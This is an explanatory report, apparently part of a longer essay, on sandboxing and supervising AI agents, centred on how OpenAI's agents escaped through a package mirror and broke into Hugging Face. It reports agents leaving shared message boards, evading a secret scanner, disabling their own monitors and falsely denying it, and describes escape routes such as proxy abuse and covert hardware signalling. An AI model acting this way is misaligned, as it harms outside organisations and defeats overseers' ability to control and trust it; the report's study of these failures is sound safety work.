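Fewer prompts don't necessarily lead to better answers either. In another part of Yan's experiment, people supervised the assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what they had asked for. One group of 34 decided whether to approve every action. A second group of 44 decided on only ten actions that a model had flagged, including all seven excessive ones. The first group approved 40.3% of the excessive actions and the second 46.1%.

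Some of those approvals were probably sensible. More than 80% of each group let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, a call nobody had requested but few people would mind. The experiment still shows that people will approve excessive actions even when they see few requests. But eighteen prompts may be too few to wear anybody down, so the experiment doesn't rule out that cutting prompts would help someone who faces hundreds a day.

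A sandbox that doesn't fit the user's work brings approval prompts back. When a command fails inside the sandbox, some agents offer to run it again outside. Zhong and colleagues found that repeated offers push users to disable the sandbox entirely. A researcher whose agent can't reach the GPU may get this offer every time she tests her code, and as she approves each one, she learns to see the sandbox as just an obstacle.

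### A second model as reviewer

The third replacement gives the repeated decisions to another AI model. In Claude Code's auto mode, edits within the project and actions that can't change anything, such as reading a file, go ahead immediately. A classifier, here a language model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe, checks most of the rest. It first gives a quick yes or no, with a bias towards blocking. If the answer is no, it checks the action again, this time reasoning before it decides.

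The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to approve an action. When an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason and usually tries a safer approach. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in one session, the user makes the decisions again. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists auto mode as the default mode on every plan from version 2.1.283.

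Codex runs in a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews only its requests to leave. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's own limits stay the same. In the snapshot of 10,000 actions, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests. After four of the seven denials, Codex found a safer alternative, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user.

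| Reviewer | What it judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code auto mode | 10,000 real actions by Anthropic staff's agents | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Claude Code auto mode | 52 real actions that went beyond the user's request | Missed 17% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Missed 5.7% |
| Claude Code auto mode | The dangerous commands from the study of 1,053 testers | Missed 11% |
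| Codex Auto-review | Real requests to leave the sandbox at OpenAI | Denied 0.9% |
| Codex Auto-review | Artificial cases of an agent overstepping its task | Missed 9.7% |
| Codex Auto-review | Artificial attacks through hidden instructions | Missed 0.7% |

The two companies used different tests, so readers can't use the figures to rank the products. The 17% is the most realistic estimate of missed actions, but it represents only about nine misses. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a user who asks an agent to tidy up a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic concedes that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action.

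Outside researchers have begun to test these reviewers too. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested those in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files. The reviewers do better when the limits of the user's permission are explicit, so a researcher could help by writing "cancel job 4172" instead of "cancel my job". Users may still find it hard to understand a reviewer's decision. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, compared 21 proposed permission systems with five commercial agents and found sizable gaps in transparency and user control.

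The main objection to using these reviewers for containment is that they mostly guard against a well-meaning agent that goes too far or an outsider who hijacks it. Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review does not protect against scheming, in which a model deliberately hides its aims. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, where Auto-review doesn't check its actions. A laboratory that suspects its model of deception therefore can't let a reviewer decide whether to lift a security-critical limit. It can still use one for routine decisions within those limits, if it accepts the extra computation.

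### False alarms and tripwires

Tripwires, the automatic checks that halt a run, can wear people out much as approval prompts do. Babcock and colleagues warned in 2017 that developers might ignore or disable tripwires that seemed to give false positives, "to disastrous effect". They described two kinds: technical tripwires, which look for signs such as code running where it shouldn't, and semantic tripwires, which examine the AI's thoughts or plans. The paper gives no cases of people disabling either kind, but simple arithmetic shows why they might.

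Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions a day, two of them harmful, and a tripwire detects 99% of harmful actions but wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. It raises an average of 1.98 true alarms and 99.98 false ones a day. Only about one alarm in 51 is real, although the tripwire classifies 99% of actions correctly.

In general, let h be the share of actions that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate. The share of alarms that are real is

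hd / (hd + (1 − h)f).

When h is tiny, the false-alarm rate f matters far more than the detection rate d. In this example, perfect detection would add only 0.02 true alarms a day, while cutting f to 0.1% would remove 90 false ones.

| Detection rate | False-alarm rate | True alarms a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1% | 1.98 | 100 | 2% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.98 | 10 | 17% |
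| 90% | 0.1% | 1.8 | 10 | 15% |
| 90% | 0.01% | 1.8 | 1 | 64% |

If each alarm takes five minutes to investigate, the first tripwire's alarms take eight and a half hours a day, nearly all of it wasted. If each alarm halts the run, training stops about every 14 minutes, and a researcher with a deadline will probably switch the tripwire off. Even if she leaves it on, she may stop taking it seriously. If she dismisses half of the true alarms along with the false ones, she and the tripwire together will stop only about half of the harmful actions.

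Reducing false alarms usually means missing more real problems. Anthropic's figures for the two stages of auto mode show this trade-off. The quick first check alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of those that went too far. Adding the second check cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. With 10,000 actions a day, two of them harmful, false alarms would fall from about 850 a day to 40, but the system would miss a harmful action about every three days instead of every eight.

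Auto mode can tolerate those 40 false alarms because the agent usually only has to retry once, and no person has to deal with it. Letting the agent retry is fine when a coding agent has picked a clumsy command. It is much riskier when a tripwire is meant to catch a model trying to escape, because a retry gives the model another chance. When that kind of tripwire fires, somebody has to stop the run and find out what happened, so false alarms need to be rare.

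False alarms often share a cause, so they can be easier to reduce than the percentages suggest. If most of the hundred come from the program-repair model installing libraries, one rule exempting the package mirror would prevent them. But with that rule, there would also be no alarm if the model attacked the mirror.

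## What went wrong when OpenAI's sandbox allowed package installation?

OpenAI had cut its test sandboxes off from the internet but let its models install software through an internal package mirror, which was itself online. In the summer of 2026, the models exploited flaws in the mirror to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had approved the mirror so that the models' tools would work, and no researcher had opened a forbidden connection.

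### Why the agents could install packages

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can attack software. In each task, an agent has to use a particular vulnerability in a program to retrieve hidden data called a flag. OpenAI ran the test with some safeguards switched off to learn what its models could do without them.

In its August 2026 technical report, OpenAI says it wanted each agent to have a usable computer, with a shell, Python, a browser and the ability to install packages. It controlled network access separately. An agent attacking a program may need a debugger, a compiler and several libraries, and the test's designers can't easily predict which ones. If the agent failed without them, the result might show only that it lacked a tool.

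OpenAI ran its own copy of Artifactory, a package manager from the company JFrog, and had the sandboxes install packages from that. Connecting every sandbox to the public repositories would have given tens of thousands of agents a direct connection to outside servers. With Artifactory, only one service needed to contact the repositories, and installations were less likely to fail because of a fault elsewhere. Some workloads could also read web pages through a second service, WebCache, which applied central controls.

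This was a sensible improvement on open internet access. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that Artifactory fetched packages from the internet when a workload needed them. This made it a proxy in the Python Packaging User Guide's terms, rather than a mirror, which could have run offline.

### How a package mirror becomes a route out

A sandbox that installs packages through such a proxy never connects to the internet directly. But an agent that can get the proxy to fetch something other than a package can use the proxy's connection to read web pages or send data out. Security specialists call this server-side request forgery.

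A firewall around the sandbox can't prevent this, because the agent contacts only the mirror, which is allowed. A second firewall could restrict the mirror to a short list of repositories. OpenAI's mirror evidently had no effective limit of this kind, since by early June agents were using it to reach outside addresses of their choice.

The mirror's storage caused a different problem. A mirror keeps packages so that the next workload can get them quickly, which also lets one workload leave something for another to find. Babcock and colleagues had wanted containers to keep simultaneous experiments apart, and OpenAI gave each agent its own sandbox. But the agents all shared the mirror, and they began using its storage to leave each other messages.

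Many workloads logged in to Artifactory with the same credential, which widened the risk. The credential let agents store files as well as install packages, so they could leave one another notes without exploiting any flaw. In June, agents found a flaw in how Artifactory renewed logins and used the shared credential to gain administrator powers. Any other workload with that credential could have tried the same thing, and investigators couldn't have identified the workload responsible from the login alone.

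Agents later found previously unknown flaws in how Artifactory stored software-container images and processed Ruby packages. A package manager has to handle many formats, and each needs code that could contain a mistake. OpenAI relied on Artifactory to separate the agents from the internet, which made all of that code part of the sandbox's outer barrier, although JFrog had built Artifactory to distribute software.

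### From a missing file to a break-in

The first known file that agents wrote to Artifactory dates from 20 April. On 8 May, an agent in a training run had to fill in a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, which its sandbox blocked. OpenAI had not meant to make the task impossible. The agent tried and failed to reach the files through Artifactory, one of the few tools it had. Four days later, another agent lacked a protein database file and left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. More agents found the notes and added their own. By 26 May, some had reached the internet through Artifactory, partly by using information from the notes.

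OpenAI had several chances to stop this before the attack on Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What OpenAI's staff did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board and cases of forbidden internet access | Leaders of the July response were still unaware of the board's significance |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a scan of the internal network, which responders traced to an ExploitGym run | On-call staff advised that the run need not stop |
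| 4–6 July | Heavy agent activity made Artifactory unavailable, and responders found that someone had gained administrator access | Took Artifactory offline, rebuilt it, removed the shared credential from new workloads and blocked the known flaw |
| 7 July | The rebuilt mirror was in service | Restarted the cyber evaluations |
| 8 July | Agents reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Did not detect it |
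| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Did not detect it |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity involving Artifactory's internal accounts | Began stopping the runs |

Agents had gained administrator access the day before the 27 June alert, but responders didn't discover this until 5 July. They did learn in June that agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory and using it to move through the network. OpenAI gives no reason for the advice to let the run continue. The staff may have expected a hacking test to set off security alarms, and so mistaken a real warning for another false one.

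The fixes of 5 and 6 July dealt with the flaw responders had found, but agents could still contact a service that could contact the internet. The repair seemed to hold at first, because three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, however, agents reached a public bug-tracking page. They also made a new message board by creating folders in the mirror's storage with messages as the folder names. Removing the shared credential didn't prevent this, because creating a folder required no login.

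On 9 July, an agent took control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to connect directly to the internet, but OpenAI's network controls blocked it. The agent then got out through Artifactory, the route OpenAI had approved for installing packages.

Once online, agents found 14 Hugging Face credentials that had leaked into a public dataset. They used these, along with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, to run commands on 41 of its servers and download four private code repositories. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI still didn't know that its agents were responsible, and contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was affected.

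OpenAI found out because the agents had also attacked the company's own network, which set off an alert on 19 July, eleven and a half days after agents had regained internet access. Staff began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. During that time, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool. On 20 July, responders matched credentials in the agents' files to the ones stolen from Hugging Face.

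OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor its models' written reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. That may be true, but OpenAI improved the system with hindsight. Staff had also received a relevant alert on 27 June and let the run continue, so an earlier alert would have helped only if somebody had acted on it.

### What the independent investigation found

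METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent. The rest were mostly or entirely copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model.

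METR's findings support OpenAI's account of how agents came to use the mirror. Agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat. Because the tasks involved flaws in existing software, the agents often thought of downloading another version of the program or searching for instructions, which led them to the package mirror. There they saw traces of packages that other agents had fetched. They could post messages with only the minimal permissions needed to install packages, so removing administrator rights would not have isolated them from each other. OpenAI would have needed a mirror that hid each workload's activity from the others.

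The board also weakened limits that had nothing to do with the network. One agent with little budget left gave its notes to another that had the same task and a much larger budget, so ending the first agent's run would not have ended its work. After one agent found a way to read files on a Hugging Face server, hundreds of others could use the same method within hours.

The two accounts emphasize different motives for the agents' behavior. OpenAI's technical report describes agents that looked for solutions online. METR found that within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They kept going because they believed an automatic scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers. METR concludes that they attacked Hugging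 Face mainly to learn how the imaginary check worked. OpenAI's shorter account also describes this mistake, so OpenAI and METR don't contradict each other on this point. But if METR is right, hiding the answers more carefully would not have removed the main motive for the attack.

The METR and OpenAI accounts are harder to reconcile on whether agents tampered with the records. METR found that at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 transcripts it studied contained false command results, in which an agent appeared to run one command while running another. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, and the steps that set them up remained visible. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. Both statements can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts METR received. Babcock and colleagues had wanted a container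 to keep its logs out of the AI system's control, but here the agents at least partly controlled what one set of records showed.

METR had six days at OpenAI's offices, and almost all its data came from 7 July or later. It relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could remove confidential information from the report, but METR says the report notes every removal that mattered to its conclusions. In the LessWrong discussion *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, one reader argued that nobody should call such a report independent, because OpenAI could also refuse METR access next time.

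That objection applies more strongly to the staff's decisions than to the agents' behaviour. METR had the agents' messages and raw reasoning and checked them against each other, but it had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. OpenAI is therefore the only source for why staff let the June run continue and restarted the evaluations in July.

### What agents do when a tool is missing

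Before the incident, people worried mainly about how researchers would respond to an unusable container, but the technical report shows that models respond to one too. During training, the models involved increasingly probed their surroundings for weaknesses, and OpenAI found that they did this particularly often when expected tools or internet access were missing or broken.

In one exercise, an agent had to publish a post on a practice social-media site with an "updated" time of exactly noon on a certain date. The site had no way to set that time. The agent explored the machine, found that its browser ran with administrator privileges, and used them to change the time. The training software then rewarded it for completing the task.

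Reinforcement learning makes rewarded behaviour more likely, so a single gap in the tools can have a lasting effect on how a model behaves. If the program-repair researcher's container blocks a library that an exercise needs, a model that gives up earns nothing, while one that gets around the block may earn the full reward. Thousands of such exercises would train the model to treat the container's limits as part of the problem it has to solve. An earlier model might have been too weak to get around the block, and the researcher would have seen only a failed exercise.

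OpenAI reports that this kind of probing increased during one of the training runs behind the internal model. But it gives no figures comparing exercises where the tools worked with exercises where they failed, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from missing tools. Some of it clearly had other causes. Another agent had to recreate a software library that it could test but not read. Nothing was broken, but the agent found a flaw in the testing set-up, copied the original library and received a reward.

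Wider access doesn't necessarily help either. On 13 May, an agent needed the same protein database file that had prompted the first note on the board. This agent had internet access through WebCache, but after several ordinary searches failed, it tried to get the file from Hugging Face with somebody else's leaked credential. A copy of the file in the sandbox would have removed the reason to search.

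The ExploitGym figures show how strongly hopeless tasks affected the agents. None of OpenAI's models had ever produced a correct answer for 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. If that percentage counts each task once, an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as a solved one.

Time explains part of this, because agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to find the board, and an agent that can't solve its task has more reason to use its whole budget. The 198 tasks also had no known solution, which is different from lacking a tool, but a container can make an ordinary task impossible too. The spreadsheet exercise in May would have been easy if the sandbox had contained the files.

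ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its target programs are impossible to exploit with the intended vulnerability, which seems to conflict with OpenAI's 22%. A likely explanation is that OpenAI counted a task as solved whenever a model produced the right flag, even by another method. One reader in the LessWrong discussion wanted OpenAI to stop using the test because of the impossible tasks. Removing them would help, but METR notes that it isn't always easy to tell whether a vulnerability can be exploited. A test of the limits of a model's ability will probably always include some tasks the model can't do, so an agent also needs an acceptable way to give up.

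### Agents that work around restrictions

OpenAI had seen similar persistence in a model that its own staff were using. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes this model, which could work alone for very long periods. It often kept trying after it hit a sandbox limit, whereas earlier models usually stopped and went back to the user.

In one test, the model had to find a faster way to train a small language model. The user told it to post the results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the public benchmark's instructions asked for a submission on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The sandbox blocked access to GitHub. Older models had given up on submitting, but this model spent an hour finding a vulnerability in the sandbox and then made the submission.

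In another case, a security scanner blocked the model after detecting a login token in the model's code. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and rejoined them while the program ran, so the scanner never processed the whole token. The model told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner.

The model also started a second session of Codex with a flag that turns off approvals, to use a command-line tool that would have worked without the flag. This resembles a researcher using `--privileged` when one small permission would do. It suggests that agents may choose a broad fix even when a narrow one is available.

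OpenAI paused access to the model, trained it to retain instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that reviews its full sequence of actions. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and those they missed were minor. After several weeks of renewed use, OpenAI had seen no serious attempts to get around the safeguards.

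In October, however, OpenAI disclosed two cases in which agents had weakened the monitoring itself (Zorz, 2026, *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*). In the first, a researcher asked an agent to build test tasks from feedback in a Slack channel and told it not to post anything there while it searched. When the safety monitor stalled, the agent at first decided that the ban on posting didn't apply to automatic alerts. A second agent working for it agreed and warned against silencing them. The first agent then ordered the alerts turned off anyway. The monitor still recorded its findings, but nobody received them.

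In the second case, a user asked an agent to copy part of a system from a reference version. Another agent had already told it never to disable the monitor. When the agent passed the work to a helper, it weakened this instruction to monitoring "as appropriate" to the reference code, and both agents took that as permission to remove the monitor. They also replaced a test that required monitoring with one that required there to be no monitoring. When the user asked whether the monitor was gone, the agent falsely denied removing it.

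Only the first case began with something that had stopped working. In the second, the monitor wasn't blocking the agents' work, and they removed it to match the reference code. Missing tools therefore can't explain all such behaviour. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), OpenAI suggested that the agents' behaviour might be a "benign" form of over-persistence but said it had no satisfying explanation.

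Both agents had permission to edit the monitoring settings, so neither needed to exploit a flaw. Zorz reports that OpenAI had also seen several cases where an agent launched new workloads with monitoring turned off. OpenAI responded by telling its automated reviewer to block such changes, and it plans to shut down workloads that lack adequate monitoring. A researcher who would never disable a monitor herself may therefore give a routine job to an agent that disables one, and she can't rely on the agent to tell her.

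### How much does the case prove about usability?

Babcock and colleagues had warned about researchers who break security-critical limits, but nobody has reported that one did so here. OpenAI designed and approved the mirror, and knew that it was connected to the internet. The incident is therefore little evidence of how often researchers break such limits. The agent most closely resembles the researchers in the warning, because it met an obstacle, looked for a way around it and found one.

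OpenAI's staff let one run continue after an alert, and they restarted the evaluations two days after discovering that someone had taken over the mirror. It's unclear from OpenAI's account whether pressure to finish the tests influenced these decisions or the staff simply misjudged the danger.

The case is much better evidence about approved exceptions. Both services that OpenAI provided for convenience carried traffic it had not intended. Agents reached arbitrary websites through Artifactory. In May, others used WebCache with leaked credentials to set up their own relay on Hugging Face, which passed on a web search. Each service had a limited purpose, but the agents could use everything it was technically able to do.

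The attack was also more likely because OpenAI ran the evaluations without the instructions and controls it gives its commercial models. In preliminary experiments after the incident, adding the production version's instructions and surrounding software cut the models' tendency to attack infrastructure by a factor of more than 100. With those in place, the same mirror might have caused no trouble for some time. The large reasoning budgets and impossible tasks also increased the risk.

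The agents might have escaped the sandbox even without the mirror. The long-running model found a flaw in a different restriction within an hour, and on 19 July agents used a recently published flaw in the Linux kernel to take over one of OpenAI's machines. Closing the mirror would have forced the agents to find another route. That could have given staff more time to notice them, but it wouldn't have made the sandbox secure.

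An offline mirror would have been a narrower exception. With no internet connection, it couldn't have fetched web pages. If workloads had also been unable to write to it, they couldn't have used its storage to exchange messages. But somebody must choose the packages in advance, and an agent that needs a missing package will be stuck. The training runs suggest that stuck agents are the most likely to probe. A laboratory that removes an exception therefore has to supply what the exception provided, or change the task so that the agent doesn't need it.

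eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, have disclosed cases in which models accessed real organisations during evaluations. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR says Anthropic's incidents included agents that escaped sandboxes to cheat on tasks.

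A simple connection test before a run should reveal whether an evaluation was accidentally left connected to the internet. OpenAI's sandboxes would probably have passed that test because they had no direct internet connection. To find the weakness, a tester would have had to list every service the sandbox could contact and check what each of those services could reach.

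## What does stricter containment cost a research organisation?

After the break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped many of its research workloads while it checked what each one could reach. It paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever a run could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. Engineers restored a limited, more secure way to run code fairly quickly, then reviewed the workloads one at a time to decide which could restart and which needed changes first.

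Stricter containment has one-time costs, such as the engineering time needed to adapt a workload to a new sandbox. Other costs continue for as long as the measure is in place, such as the extra computing that every later run needs. Some research is also delayed or never done. OpenAI has published a few figures, but none for the work it lost.

### Halted workloads

By 18 August 2026, OpenAI had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, but that the largest planned reinforcement-learning run was still on hold. Many workloads for Astra, an upcoming model, were also on hold because engineers had not yet moved them to the new environments. A week later, OpenAI was still holding back Astra's release, according to Axios' *OpenAI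 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

OpenAI chose to move safety research first, but didn't say how many workloads were waiting or how long each took to move. In a hypothetical queue of 60 workloads, with engineers moving five a week, the average wait is six and a half weeks and the last five workloads wait twelve. If ten of the 60 are safety research and go first, they are all running again within two weeks, and the others wait a little longer on average. This order protects the research that a laboratory most needs after an incident.

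Despite the priority given to safety work, some of it may be among the slowest to return. OpenAI applied its strictest requirements to everything involving Astra and to all cyber-related workloads. The cyber-related workloads include tests of whether a model can break into computers, which are safety research but also need the strongest barriers.

Researchers at the back of the queue also have the strongest reason to look for a workaround, unless the clusters block all unmigrated workloads.

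### Monitoring

OpenAI also extended its automatic monitoring, which had previously focused on frontier training runs and models used by its own staff, and had not covered every run that used tools. The new system starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity at every token, or fragment of text, it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute and examine the model's actions and any available reasoning.

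OpenAI estimates that this monitoring uses compute equal to roughly 20% of the inference compute being monitored, though the figure varies a lot between workloads. Inference means running a model, as opposed to updating its weights. In reinforcement learning, a model has to produce many attempts, which are then used to update its weights, so inference can be a large share of the total compute.

Suppose inference takes 70% of the computing in the program-repair researcher's job. Monitoring increases that portion by 20%, which adds 14% to the whole job. With a fixed number of GPUs, she can complete about 12% fewer runs in a year, as if the cluster had stood idle for 45 days. If inference took only 30% of the computing, monitoring would add 6%, and she would lose about 21 days. Over a year, the overhead could easily take more computing time from her than a two-week pause, though it attracts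 less attention.

A laboratory can make up for the computing power that monitoring uses by buying more chips. Monitoring doesn't require researchers to do anything differently, so it does little to reduce their willingness to comply.

That changes when the system detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary and pages the safety, security and research teams. They are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. Somebody therefore has to be available at all hours, and some harmless runs will presumably stop because nobody could clear them in time. The 20% doesn't include the disruption from false alarms, which may be the most irritating part of the system, and OpenAI has not published how often they occur.

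Monitoring costs have probably grown since August. The requirement then covered training and evaluations with tools for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, plus all use of Astra with tools. By November, OpenAI was monitoring every internal use of its models with tools, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident*.

### A stored copy of the web

An agent that will search the web for its users has to practise searching. OpenAI used to let some training runs search the live internet. In October it announced that all training of its most advanced models would use a stored copy instead until better safeguards existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI cuts live internet from all frontier model training*).

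*OpenAI造了个“假互联网”，两个被隔离的AI竟靠CPU缓存暗中传话* (2026), an article from the Chinese business site Huxiu, gives the fullest description. OpenAI saves and indexes a large number of real web pages, so a model can search, choose a result and read the page much as it would online. The model can still use a browser, run code and operate a computer. Each task's permissions determine which tools, files and services the model can reach, and agents meant to cooperate can share particular resources.

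A saved copy of web pages preserves most practice in finding and reading information, but it is less suited to tasks that change something. A saved page from an online shop can show a price, but it can't take an order. A model also can't find a page that nobody saved, or learn what happened after the copy was made. If the program-repair model needs the manual for an obscure library, it will have the manual only if someone predicted the need and saved it.

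A laboratory can build working replicas of websites for interactive tasks. WebArena, an independent research project that Huxiu describes, includes a shop, a forum and a software development site. They all run on the tester's own machines. An agent can create a code repository there, and the test then checks that the repository exists. Building such a replica takes more work than saving pages, and someone has to build one for every type of site the model should learn to use.

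OpenAI's machines still have outside connections, which the company needs to collect performance measurements, store logs and check the identity of users and services. Two of these three uses serve oversight, so a laboratory that cut the connections would find it harder to see what its models were doing.

The change also shows that some people were too pessimistic about what is practical. *OpenAI odstřihla trénink AI od internetu* (Kurfürst, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that people at AI laboratories had recently called disconnecting development from the internet almost unfeasible. They may have meant complete disconnection, which OpenAI hasn't achieved. But OpenAI did remove live browsing, which seems to be the hardest use of the internet to replace.

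### The pause in September

The stored web didn't keep every model offline. On 20 September, OpenAI was training an internal research model on search tasks, and all its web traffic was supposed to go to the stored copy. The model had to identify a person from biographical details and clues about a blog. When the search tool found nothing, the model tried other search engines, then looked for other ways to connect.

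The model reached a public chatbot through a misconfigured Domain Name System (DNS) server that could still contact the internet. DNS turns website names into the numerical addresses that computers use. The model asked the chatbot for the capital of France and received the answer "Paris". It then sent the chatbot its clues about a person it was trying to identify, but never worked out who the person was.

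OpenAI stopped the run, then paused training, evaluation and any tool use for its most capable models. Prokerala's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026) quotes the company's explanation. OpenAI had argued that the run was safe by assuming that the model couldn't reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. The first assumption had failed, so OpenAI wanted to confirm the repair and test the rest of the system before continuing. The pause lasted 11 days, until 1 October.

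The breach was small by ordinary measures, and a company with looser standards would probably have corrected the server's settings and carried on. OpenAI lost much more because it treated one hole as evidence about the whole barrier, which was reasonable given how quickly its repair of the package mirror had failed in July. How much an organisation loses through strict containment therefore depends partly on how often its barriers fail. A laboratory that finds such holes before a run starts doesn't have to stop everything partway through.

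The pause also suggests that OpenAI had to do more than move old workloads. This one had already moved to the stored web and still needed more work.

### Attacks on the new barriers

OpenAI then had teams of its strongest models attack the new environment, which is called red-teaming. The models tried to reach the internet, cross internal security boundaries and pass messages between tasks meant to be isolated. Constantin reports that the exercise used hundreds of billions of tokens. At an illustrative price of $10 per million, 300 billion tokens would cost $3 million, which a large laboratory could afford but most university groups could not.

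Some agents escaped from their microVM sandboxes by chaining several bugs together. Others sent signals between separate virtual machines on the same computer by affecting how quickly its hardware responded. In a test where agents started with full control of the host machine, one used a permitted connection to the service that collects performance measurements, which OpenAI had kept for oversight. The agent reached a part of that service that should have been blocked and got it to fetch outside addresses, which gave the agent a way out.

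OpenAI had made these attacks easier than normal. According to Huxiu, it gave the agents source code, settings and documents about vulnerabilities, and in most of the signalling tests it gave hints about how to communicate. The results therefore help defenders see which barriers might fail if an earlier one has already failed, but they don't show that an ordinary training run would have escaped.

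Constantin reports that OpenAI found no easy escape that its monitors would miss, but that it expects future models to find flaws it doesn't know about. OpenAI sent fixes to gVisor, Kata Containers, the Linux kernel and the project behind Docker, so other laboratories get some of the benefit without the expense. In late October, two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reported several new flaws in OpenAI's internal systems, according to Wallstreetcn's *OpenAI：在加强安全措施且断开互联网连接的情况下，恢复了前沿AI训练*.

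A laboratory could end the signalling problem by never running two workloads on the same computer, but small jobs would then leave much of each machine unused. OpenAI instead made repairs and added monitoring for the signals, which saves hardware but leaves some risk.

Red-teaming is a continuing expense, because a barrier that held against one model may not hold against the next. Safety documentation is another. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run.

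### Is an isolated test realistic?

Anthropic made a similar change on 9 October, when it cut live internet access for all its internal evaluations. On 23 July it had begun reviewing its own incidents, the earliest from April.

The two rules apply to different work. OpenAI's October rule mainly affects what its models can practise during training. If the stored web is a poor substitute for the live web, the models may be worse at browsing. In an evaluation, which is meant to measure what a model can do, a poor substitute could give Anthropic a misleadingly low score. Anthropic might then apply too few safeguards to a dangerous model.

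Some evaluators argue against isolation because it makes tests less realistic. Dan Lahav, the chief executive of Irregular, a company that tests AI models, said that evaluators need to get models "as close as possible to the actual threat scenario". An isolated agent can't download tools, read manuals or look up known flaws, as a human attacker can. Federico Charosky, who founded the security firm Quorum Cyber, argued that models are already being tested on the internet, whether anyone intended it or not. Both spoke to The Next Web for *AI firms debate connecting test sandboxes to the internet after breaches* (2026).

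Charosky's point may be true, but accidental tests on the internet are a weak reason to run deliberate ones there. Lahav's argument is stronger, since an agent may fail an isolated test only because it lacks a tool.

The first reason to isolate tests of AI models is to protect people outside the test, who never agreed to take part. Gabriel Bernadett-Shapiro, a research scientist at the security company SentinelOne, warned that these models may have victims nobody knows about. Wallstreetcn reports that OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity involving its agents. In *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack*, Alspach (2026) reports that several security experts think tests of the most capable models may need environments with no connection to outside networks.

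Most of the parties in this dispute have something to gain. Irregular's configuration mistakes let models reach the internet during evaluations, so it benefits if people see some internet access as a normal part of testing. Security companies can sell both isolation and help to the victims of an escape. AI developers save engineering work if live internet access remains acceptable, but they face the blame when it goes wrong.

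The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body with less of a commercial stake, also chose live internet access for at least one test. According to OpenAI, the institute gave agents simulated networks to attack and let them download tools from the internet, to better match the conditions a human attacker would have. It also turned off the safeguards that normally block hacking. GPT-5.6 Sol then took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the simulated network.

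The institute had told the agents which networks they could attack but not how they could use the internet, and it considers this omission a possible contributing cause. Clearer instructions would cost almost nothing, but they can't be the only barrier, because agents at OpenAI have gone around explicit restrictions.

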